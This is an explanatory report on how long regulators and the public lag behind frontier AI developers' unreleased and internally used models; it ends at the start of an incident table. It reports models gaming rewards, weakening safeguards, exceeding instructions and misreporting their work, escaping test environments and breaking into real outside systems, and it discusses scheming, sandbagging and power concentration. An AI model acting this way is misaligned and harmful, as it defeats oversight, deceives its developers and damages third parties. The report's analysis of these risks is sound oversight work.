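# Regulators' lag behind unreleased and internally used frontier AI models

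## What regulators can see before a model is released

Staff at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, could use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to the company's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic announced the model publicly on 7 April.

During the six weeks in between, people outside Anthropic could learn what the model could do only from the company or by accident. Such gaps are ordinary. Mythos Preview is a *frontier model*, a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. The companies that train such models, called *frontier developers*, know about a new one before anyone else. The *regulator's lag* is the time between a company learning that its model has some capability and the responsible public authority learning it. The *public's lag* starts at the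 same moment and ends when the public finds out.

The lag matters because most AI rules took their timing from product law. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, list the assumptions that came with it: a company develops a product before deploying it, the danger comes from outside users, and duties begin when the product enters the market. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that comparing models to products is a mistake. Crash tests before sale make sense for cars because the main risk falls on the buyer, but a powerful model can harm third parties before the company releases it, for instance if somebody steals it. METR prefers to compare models to dangerous pathogens, whose researchers must take security measures long before anyone uses their work.

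### From pretraining to general release

A model's development begins with pretraining, in which it learns broad knowledge about the world from huge quantities of text, images and other data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The training team knows how big the run is and can monitor the results. Some developers rent their chips, in which case the data centre's owner presumably knows that a very large job is running, but not much about what it will produce. A regulator knows nothing at this stage unless the developer tells it, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

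The developer can learn about a model before training ends, because it saves copies (snapshots) at intervals and tests them. Anthropic wrote that early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would have very strong general capabilities, and that this worried the company enough to add a new safety check before staff used the model widely. So the company had some knowledge of the model's capabilities before 24 February.

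After pretraining, developers train the model further on selected examples and reward it for good outputs, a stage called post-training. They typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications, so the company accumulates test results throughout this stage. For example, Anthropic ran an automated review of several hundred thousand transcripts of Mythos Preview's behaviour in training and found that the model occasionally got around network restrictions to download data that let it shortcut its task. Such attempts occurred in about 0.05% of training episodes. Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safeguards and so better show the most a model can do. Customers normally get the version with safeguards.

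Internal testing goes on throughout, but it becomes more formal when the company must make a decision. Anthropic had let staff use snapshots of earlier models as soon as the tests run during training looked good enough. But it held back the first usable version of Mythos Preview from its internal coding agents for 24 hours, restricted it to a small group, and ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel before research leaders lifted the block.

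Companies can also invite outsiders to test a model before release, and these testers know more about it than the public but less than the company. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and some of the testers were government organisations. The testers found that the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no other frontier model had managed. Anthropic described these results as a lower bound because the model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

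The company's staff then begin using the model for real work. Through this internal use, a developer can learn things that its tests missed. The 24-hour check did not catch the most concerning behaviours of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic discovered them only by monitoring what the model did for its staff afterwards. No outsider was in a position to discover them.

In a limited release, the developer gives only chosen partners access to the model. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, Anthropic gave access to 12 American technology companies, including Apple and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations that it did not name. At this stage, dozens of private organisations may know from their own experience what a model can do, while the authorities in the countries where they operate do not. Officials cannot open an account and try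 the model themselves until general release, the last step.

In practice, these stages overlap. Anthropic gave early versions of Mythos Preview to staff and some outside pilot users while it was still adjusting the training. Not all models reach the last stage, and Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview. In the summer of 2025, an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) noted that the public would not be able to use the model for months, so people knew of the result but could not examine the model that produced it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to keep more of their most advanced systems exclusively in-house, possibly for as long as the systems are in use. A regulatory duty that begins at release applies late to most models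 and never applies to those that stay in-house.

### What counts as internal use

Researchers disagree about what "internal deployment", the usual term in the literature, should cover. Stix and colleagues define it as making a system available "for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper adopt nearly the same wording, including the important word "exclusively", but add that the system must be operational. This means that it performs tasks and generates value, unlike a tool still under construction.

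In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose counting a model as internally deployed if its developer uses it for "privileged tasks", even if the company also sells it. Privileged tasks are those that materially shape the developer's research, development or operational infrastructure. The six they list are AI research and development, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, alignment and safety research, and maintaining core infrastructure.

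Mythos Preview shows a gap in the exclusive definition. Some early-access customers were testing the model by late March 2026. Read strictly, the definition stopped applying once the first of them logged in, although Anthropic's staff could go on using the model for the same work with the same permissions. One defense is that Stix and colleagues and Kwon and Casper are defining *systems*, and that a model with access to a company's private code and permission to launch training runs is a different system from the one customers get, even if the underlying model is the same. Kwon and Casper's opening example fits this reading, since it is Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic sells, configured to access the company's own codebase. This defense works, but somebody then has to decide when two set-ups of one model are different systems, and in practice that would be the company.

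The definition by privileged tasks misses some models that only the developer can use. Suppose a company keeps a model entirely to itself and uses it to analyse detailed records of its users' behaviour, so as to make its feed more engaging, much like a case Kwon and Casper describe. This use is not on the list of privileged tasks, so Charnock and colleagues would not count it as internal deployment. They prefer to call models that only the developer can use *unreleased models* and to treat them as a related but separate problem, and they expect that such models will very likely do privileged work anyway. That seems likely for a company whose only business is AI, but less likely for one that also runs a social network.

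In its widest sense, *internal use* means any use of a model for real work inside the company that made it, whether or not outsiders can use it too. If the model is on sale, anyone can measure its abilities, but outsiders don't know what work the company gives it, with what permissions or under what supervision. If the model is unreleased, they don't know its abilities either.

### Why a released model gives off signals

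Once a model is on the market, information about it no longer depends on its maker. Users complain when it fails and post examples when it does something remarkable. Academics and evaluation groups run their own tests, journalists look into incidents, and rival companies have a strong incentive to find out how good it is. A regulator can follow all this with little effort. For example, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's measurements of how useful public models are for AI research, a capability that the companies also track internally. Such measurements are imperfect, and the post's full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, but anyone who doubts the results can test the same models.

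An unreleased model has no customers to complain about it, and independent testers can't access it. Kwon and Casper make the strong claim that information about internal deployment gets out only when companies choose to disclose it. Regulators need information to know where to look, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it. For example, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would let officials demand code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they would first have to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site with access to monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols before the trial begins.

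"No signals" is slightly too strong, since the magazine Fortune revealed Mythos Preview's existence on 26 March 2026, twelve days before the announcement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, explained that the software behind Anthropic's blog made uploaded files public unless someone changed a setting, which had left close to 3,000 unpublished files publicly accessible. One was a draft announcement of a model that had finished training and was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". When asked about it, Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model with early-access customers.

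The leak shortened the public's lag by almost two weeks, but no one can count on another leak. It was also a poor substitute for the evidence people can gather from a released model. The leaked text was Anthropic's own description, in a draft written as much for marketing as for information, and Fortune's readers could not check it against the model.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR's staff examine the strongest models each company had in-house at the time. This is much better evidence than a leaked draft, because METR could work with the models themselves. The exercise was a voluntary pilot, so it fits Kwon and Casper's description of information that flows when companies want it to.

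### The regulator's lag and the public's lag

The British government learned about Mythos Preview before the public did, but most other European governments did not. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published its own assessment within a week of the announcement. POLITICO asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about their contacts with Anthropic. Only the German agency, the BSI, confirmed that it was in talks, which had given it some understanding of how the model worked but no chance to test it. The other agencies apparently knew little beyond what the press had reported.

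The BSI's position also shows that an authority can know more or less about a model's capabilities. It may hear that a model exists, receive the company's account of what the model can do, or test the model itself, and months can pass between these steps. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing a Mythos model only in September 2026, five months after the April announcement, by which time the model was Mythos 5. It had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of that model's release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Britain's early access is not guaranteed either. Anthropic reportedly left the UK institute out of the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, while OpenAI let it test GPT-6 Astra before release. The same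 authority's lag can therefore vary from company to company.

The two lags also need different justifications. There are reasonable grounds for delay in telling the public. METR, which wants much more openness, concedes that secrecy about a model gives some protection, and compares this to software flaws, which responsible researchers don't announce as soon as they find them. AI Frontiers suggests using the delay as an "adaptation buffer" in which defenders fix weaknesses before attackers get the same tools. Neither argument justifies a delay in telling regulators, provided they can keep the information secret. Charnock and colleagues mention two other worries companies have about regulators, that disclosure could expose their commercial strategy and that officials could find their internal practices inadequate, though from the public's point of view the second is a reason to tell the regulator.

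The start of both lags is hard to date. Anthropic had hints about Mythos Preview during training, firmer results from its tests, and then surprises from internal use. It also admitted that, late in its evaluations, it found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do. A company cannot report a capability it has not yet noticed, so it makes more sense to date the lag separately for each capability than to look for a single day when the company "knew".

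Before a model is released, regulators may not see the model in training, how the company uses it internally, or the company's research results. Those results need not involve a new model. They may include a better training method or a measurement of how much AI speeds up the company's own research. Anthropic showed METR evidence about this speedup for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Once a model is released, outsiders can test it, but they still learn little about how the company continues to use it internally, and there is no set point at which research results become public.

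## How long the lag lasts and how much progress it hides

Companies almost never publish when they learned that a model could do something, so anyone measuring the lag has to use other dates. Some companies publish when staff began using a model, and outside testers often report when they got access. Both dates are useful substitutes, but they mark different events, and confusing them has muddled the debate over whether the lag is growing.

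### The dated cases

The oldest case with usable dates is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) says OpenAI used the model internally and tested its safety for about six months before launch. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe the model in August 2022, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen's collection of published testing dates. An AI model did the research for that post and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong.

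Delaney and colleagues also say that the internal-only period has become shorter, citing GPT-5's "just three weeks of safety testing by contractors". METR spent those three weeks evaluating the model. It got its first snapshot on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. OpenAI's staff could have been using the model long before METR saw it, and Delaney and colleagues concede in a footnote that internal testing may have lasted longer. They compare six months of internal use with three weeks of outside evaluation, which can't show that internal use got shorter.

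Much better dates are available for Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it 42 days after its staff could first use it. The public's lag was at least that long, because there were earlier signs in training. The length also depends on what counts as the end of the lag. Fortune reported on the leaked draft 30 days after staff got access. People without special access could not use any model of this class until day 105, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 is a newer model that hands over to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 when it detects a cybersecurity task, so ordinary users still did not get the hacking skills that had made Anthropic hold Mythos Preview back.

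The public learned of a possible dangerous capability in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model at its release, before the model came out. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's safety policy defines "critical" models as those that can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed that Astra met this threshold, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release on 3 September. A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers had to wait some days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

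The public therefore knew something about Astra during the 27 days from the first warning to the release, but couldn't yet use it. The public's lag ran from the day OpenAI's tests first pointed to this ability until 7 August. Neither of OpenAI's two posts gives the start date.

| Model | Dates | Length | What the length measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | to March 2023 | about 6 months | internal use and safety testing before release | Delaney and colleagues |
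| GPT-5 | 10 July to 7 August 2025 | 28 days | METR's first access to release; the evaluation took three weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 to 29 September 2025 | 7 days | UK AI Security Institute's first access to release | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 to 24 November 2025 | 11 days | start of the UK institute's tests to release; the tests took eight days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | before 5 February 2026 | 3 working days | UK institute's access before release | miclchen |
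| Mythos Preview | 24 February to 26 March 2026 | 30 days | first staff use to press leak | Anthropic, Nolan |
| Mythos Preview | 24 February to 7 April 2026 | 42 days | first staff use to announcement | Anthropic |
| Mythos Preview | 24 February to 9 June 2026 | 105 days | first staff use to general release of a newer model of its class | Anthropic, Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 to 9 April 2026 | 8 days | biosecurity tests by the outside group SecureBio | miclchen |
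| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August to 3 September 2026 | 27 days | first public warning to release | Axios, OpenAI |

Only the GPT-4 row and the three Mythos Preview rows start from internal use, but the rows about outside testers show how much of a head start a government gets on the public. For the three Claude models before Mythos Preview, the UK institute's head start was between a few days and a week and a half. Anthropic described the Sonnet 4.5 arrangement as "fairly short notice". Apollo Research, another outside tester, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop.

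A head start of this size barely reduces the regulator's lag. For example, if a government had received Mythos Preview one week before the announcement, it would still have first seen the model 35 days after Anthropic's staff did. Outsiders can't do this calculation for Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI submitted the model to the US government for review before release, under a voluntary agreement whose details neither side has made public. Greg Brockman of OpenAI called the relationship "a very good partnership" but declined to explain how the process works.

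### Models that may never come out

All the periods in the table have an end. On 28 September 2026, 25 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Tests had found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to accurately report what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

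The public thus learned about two of the model's faults fairly quickly, perhaps because OpenAI had a planned launch to cancel. But outsiders can't test the model's abilities, and a company's staff can still use a model that it decides not to release.

People know even less about another OpenAI model. In July 2026, models OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reported that one was GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading public model when Forlini wrote. The other was an unreleased model that OpenAI has never named and has since deactivated. The public heard of that model only because of the damage it did. OpenAI did not learn of the attack until a week after it happened. That week falls outside both lags, because OpenAI could not report an attack it didn't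 know about.

Before 2026, companies seldom withheld a finished model from the public entirely. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, counted Mythos Preview as the first model withheld since GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. OpenAI had delayed GPT-2 as a general precaution, without knowing what effect machine-written text would have. Anthropic, by contrast, had test results showing that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

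Keeping frontier models internal may soon be common. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the models can be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

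This is serious evidence of a large gap, but poor evidence of its size. The sources are anonymous, and no model names, dates or test scores back up the claim "far more powerful". Neither company disputed the gap in the replies that Mills quotes. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". There is also some public evidence of what the models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. As with OpenAI's olympiad model in 2025, outsiders can check the proof but can't examine the model.

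When a company keeps a model internal, the public's lag has no set end. It lasts until the company describes the model's abilities, somebody leaks them, or the model does something that outsiders notice. If a rival releases an equally strong model in the meantime, the public learns what AI of that strength can do, but not that the first company had such a model earlier or what the company used it for.

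### Converting time into progress

A six-week lag hides more progress when AI is improving faster. If some measure of ability doubles every *d* months and outsiders get each model *L* months after insiders, the lag spans *L/d* doublings, so insiders are ahead on that measure by a factor of 2^(*L/d*).

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) provides one candidate for *d*. It tested models on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so the test measured research judgement rather than programming. The models' efficiency in using computing power for experiments had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, Mythos Preview's 42 days hide about a 1.4-fold gain in efficiency, and a six-month lag would hide a fourfold gain. If the doubling time halved, 42 days would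 hide about a 1.9-fold gain, nearly as much as three months hide at the current rate.

Other measures move more slowly. In August 2025, AI Frontiers reported METR's finding that the length of the software tasks AI can complete had been doubling roughly every seven months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three estimates, from the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Gundlach and colleagues. They imply that every six to eight months, better methods halve the computing power needed to train a model to a given level.

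| Doubling time | Basis | Hidden by 42 days | Hidden by 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | *TasteVal* rate, if it doubled in speed | 1.9 | 16 |
| 3 months | efficiency of experiments (*TasteVal*) | 1.4 | 4 |
| 6 months | training efficiency, fastest estimate | 1.17 | 2 |
| 7 months | length of software tasks | 1.15 | 1.8 |
| 8 months | training efficiency, slowest estimate | 1.13 | 1.7 |

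These factors are averages over time. Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months, each twice as good as the last, and releases each one after six weeks. Its staff have a model twice as good as the best public one half the time, and the same model as the public the rest of the time. The formula gives 1.4, the geometric mean of 2 and 1, but the actual gap is always either 2 or 1.

So during a lag, outsiders are behind by the full difference in capability between two models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and less than three weeks later its staff had moved on to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described as "significantly more capable". Its customers stayed on Opus 4.6 or weaker Claude models until at least April. Anthropic also found that Mythos Preview's gains were above the earlier trend, so a formula that assumes a steady trend probably understates how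 much progress those 42 days hid.

A shorter lag can hide just as much progress if ability doubles faster, because only the ratio of *L* to *d* matters in the formula. If the lag falls from six months to six weeks while the doubling time falls from a year to three months, the hidden factor stays the same. As a rough illustration, if ability was doubling every eight months at the time of GPT-4, that model's six months of internal use hid a factor of about 1.7, compared with 1.4 for Mythos Preview at the *TasteVal* rate. The lag fell by more than three quarters, but the hidden factor fell by less than a fifth. This comparison mixes two different measures, so it isn't an estimate of the change since 2023. But progress has probably sped up, and OpenAI's record of how well its base models predict text, published in November 2026, also suggests an acceleration that year.

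### Why one measure isn't enough

A factor of 1.4 in the efficiency of experiments doesn't mean that a model is 1.4 times as capable, let alone as dangerous. Different abilities improve at different speeds. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* ranked GPT-6 Astra first on its general index of capabilities in September 2026, but found that it led on mathematics benchmarks and not on software engineering. Anthropic's Mythos 5, the next model in the same class after Mythos Preview, scored only modestly higher on cyber tasks when it came out nine weeks later. A regulator who heard about Mythos 5 late would have missed little about hacking if they already knew about Mythos Preview, but a great deal if the last model they had looked at was Opus 4.8.

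Doubling times also don't capture some important changes. A model that completes nine of the ten steps in a cyberattack may be of little use to an amateur, while one that completes all ten could be very dangerous, even if their test scores are close. Tests also can't measure further improvement once a model gets a perfect score, as Astra did on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI then built a version from 20 more recent flaws, because it was worried that the model had seen some of the original material in training. The useful thing for a regulator to know is whether a model crossed a dangerous threshold during the lag, and a doubling time can't show that. The formula is better for comparing waiting periods. For example, at the *TasteVal* rate, a government that gets access 30 days before release sees the model about a third of a doubling earlier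 than the public does.

### Is the lag growing?

Delaney and colleagues think that internal-only periods have become shorter but may lengthen again. An AI Frontiers essay that Delaney co-wrote put more weight on the possible lengthening and argued that the incentive to keep models internal would only grow, which fits what Stix and colleagues expect.

Commercial pressure could shorten the lag. A model brings in no money from customers until the company releases it, and every strong release by a rival makes it less valuable. According to Forlini, OpenAI sees selling its models for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, which gave it a reason to release Astra despite the risk. The table's rows on outside testers are consistent with companies hurrying to release. Of the testing periods since 2025, only METR's access to GPT-5 comes close to the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice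 for such models treats as appropriate for most evaluations. But these rows only record when companies invited testers. A company under pressure might cut outside testing to a few days and leave internal use as long as before, in which case the regulator's lag would grow.

The argument for expecting a longer lag is that once a model can speed up an AI company's work, selling it also speeds up the company's rivals. By 2025, when AI Frontiers wrote about the problem, Google's engineers already had an internal-only coding assistant trained on the company's private data. If the incentive to hold models back were decisive, companies would now be keeping their best research models to themselves for many months.

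So far there is little sign of that in the dated cases, and Fable 5 suggests that a company has another option, which is to sell a model while keeping one of its capabilities in-house. Anthropic released Fable 5 with filters that detect work on frontier AI development, such as building the software for large training runs or designing AI chips, and pass such requests to a weaker model. The company said it feared accelerating other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. A customer who tests Fable 5 on this kind of work gets the weaker model's answers, so the release date makes the public's lag look shorter than it is for the ability that rivals would most like to have.

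Safety problems affect the dates more clearly. An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that Astra was late by "a certain number of weeks", first because the company paused everything after the Hugging Face attack and then because it spent more time on safety. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this may be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. The delay prolonged Astra's internal use but hid less progress than the formula would suggest, because OpenAI also stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks and did not restart one large run until 28 August. Although a safety delay can lengthen internal use, announcing it can shorten the public's lag. OpenAI's announcement told the public about the capability four weeks before release.

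The table is not enough to settle the dispute, because its two cases of internal use with a known length support different conclusions depending on where the count stops. Mythos Preview's period of internal use lasted six weeks up to its announcement, far shorter than GPT-4's six months. If the count runs to general release instead, GPT-4's period ended but Mythos Preview's did not, because Anthropic decided against releasing it.

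An average of internal periods can include only models that have been released, so it leaves out the longest periods. If companies released ordinary models after three weeks and never released their strongest ones, the average would be three weeks and the lag would look short. GPT-6.1 Astra and the models that Mills's sources described suggest that the industry moved somewhat toward this pattern during 2026. Most plausibly, competition has kept the wait short for models that companies consider fit to sell, while safety problems have left some stronger models with no release date.

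The most useful missing fact is the date staff first used each model, and it would not be hard to collect. Anthropic published this date for Mythos Preview. OpenAI now requires models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, so it should know the date for Astra too, but it did not give it in either of its safety posts about the model.

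## What companies do with models before release

Before release, a company mostly uses a new model for ordinary work. Staff write code and run experiments with it, and they test it, sometimes by asking it to break into computers. A rule that takes effect at release would come too late to prevent any serious harm this work does to people outside the company.

Kwon and Casper argue that internal use is "not parallel to external deployment but upstream of it", which holds even if nothing goes wrong before release. A company uses its best model to help build the next one, so its internal decisions determine what the public gets later and how soon. A regulator who examines only finished products can judge the results of those decisions only after the chance to influence them has passed.

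### Three routes to harm

An unreleased model can harm outsiders in three ways: it can act against its developer's wishes, an insider can misuse it, or somebody can steal it. Delaney and colleagues cover all three but group them differently. They name two sources of danger, misbehaving AI and malicious insiders, either of which can lead to sabotage of the company's AI research, catastrophic misuse, or theft of the model's weights. Stix and colleagues leave misuse aside and focus on loss of control and the company's own growing power.

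Their main worry about control is a "scheming" system, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. If a company used such a system for AI research, the system could gain access and resources for a long time before anyone noticed. Delaney and colleagues add that it might deliberately underperform in tests or corrupt the next generation's training data. The damage might then first show up in a later model. A rule triggered by release would direct the regulator to that model, although the cause was an earlier one that may never have been released.

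No one has shown that a frontier model has done this to its developer, but less dramatic problems occur. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents (AI systems that carry out long programming tasks) had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). An agent can do this without a secret goal if it has permission to edit the safeguard and a task that the safeguard gets in the way of.

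Employees or contractors, perhaps working with a foreign government or a criminal group, could misuse an internal model to plan a large cyberattack or develop a biological weapon. A dishonest employee is a risk at any company, but one at an AI developer also has a tool that nobody outside can match. Some of Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities the company later judged too dangerous for general release.

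Theft would make withholding a model pointless. A thief with the weights can train away the remaining safety measures, and the developer can't take the copy back. Delaney and colleagues think outside hackers would find an internal model no easier to steal than a released one, and possibly harder. But hackers who stole a model before its release would have abilities that defenders had not had a chance to prepare for.

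Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security drive that began in early April, after the security team decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. One reason was that Mythos had become capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Staff had been using Mythos Preview for at least five weeks when the drive began. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights.

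Stix and colleagues' worry about power is more speculative and doesn't require an accident or a crime. A company whose models speed up its own research could pull far ahead of everyone else without outsiders noticing, until it had enough power to disrupt democratic institutions. Rules triggered by release are especially badly suited to this scenario because the company benefits most by releasing nothing.

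### What is different inside the company

The same model can be more dangerous inside the company than outside it. Developers train public models to refuse harmful requests and add filters that block some of what gets through. Inside the company, researchers often use helpful-only versions, which are not trained to refuse, because refusals get in the way of their work.

Internal models also have wider permissions. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems that can read the company's private code, write experimental code and launch training runs, whereas a customer's chatbot can't run code on the developer's servers. Staff may also be able to change a system's standing instructions or connect it to other AI systems, so that one model decides which others to call on. Kwon and Casper point out that a single checkpoint, such as a filter on requests or a periodic audit, can't capture the combined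 risk of such an arrangement.

Access to the systems that train the next model is the permission that matters most for the future. Models now help to write training code, produce training data and grade other models' answers. Errors in this work can spread, and people may struggle to check it fast enough. Delaney and colleagues warned about this problem in April 2026, and Anthropic had already run into a version of it. By that spring the company was producing training environments, the simulated tasks a model practises on, faster than its systems could vet them. It froze changes to the environments for roughly a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating.

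Flaws of this kind can change how a model behaves. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began gaming its rewards, for example by adding excessive disclaimers to score well on honesty. Anthropic later deliberately trained another model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. All of this happened at a stage that release-based rules don't cover.

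### How much research the models already do

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on AI research by internal models. Its September post, *Research acceleration* (2026), gives the total running time of the coding agents in its research organisation. In mid-August, the agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days per day of human work. Before June, their total had been lower than the humans'. These figures measure activity, and an agent can run all day without producing anything useful.

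OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents' tasks had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI updated its figures on 18 November, using a revised method that counted only tasks completed without human help. EconoTimes reported the results:

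| Estimated time for a person | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The doubling in the first row doesn't mean that the models became twice as good, because researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, as OpenAI warned. If researchers learned to hand over the tasks that agents do well, the rate would rise even with the same model. The rate would understate the improvement if they started handing over harder tasks.

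Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The first figure matters more for safety because an agent that monitors a training run could miss, or at worst hide, a fault in the next model.

OpenAI's researchers value the agents. The median researcher's daily use cost more than $600 at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October, though a shift to more expensive models may explain part of the rise. When OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep the agents, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. But people still set the research priorities and decide what to scale up, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. *AI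 agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

The evidence from Anthropic is less systematic. Kwon and Casper cite its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code and that Claude was playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude". AI's share of the code is a poor guide to its share of the research, since a person may have decided what every line should do. Regulators see these numbers because companies choose to publish them. OpenAI itself argues that companies should be required to publicly track their progress toward self-improving AI.

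### Tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that models under test had broken into real outside systems. In the first case, Mehraj and Jayaprakash (2026) report for Reuters, an agent running on OpenAI's models began trying to escape its test environment around 9 July and was in Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. The intrusion had ended, and the FBI knew about it, before OpenAI noticed.

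OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day, and had identified three incidents by the next day. It contacted the three affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

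The first search missed some transcripts. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, while gathering material for an investigation by METR, and disclosed it on 9 September. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

All four incidents happened in a type of test that Anthropic regularly runs before release. The model was told to break into a fictional company's computers and that it had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the test had given it access. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and took data from it. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems and then got into a security firm's database. An internal research model broke into another company's systems but stopped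 when it concluded that they were real.

It is much less clear when any authority heard about this. Neither Anthropic's July post nor its August follow-up mentions telling any authority. On 10 August, US Representative Casar and 21 colleagues asked Anthropic whether it had shared information with law enforcement or government agencies (Casar, 2026). They also asked how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year, and how many of those events it had disclosed to any government body. In a second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic's reply had not addressed the question about internal models.

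| Model | Incident | Company noticed | Authorities told | Public told | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | no date given | 9 September | Anthropic |
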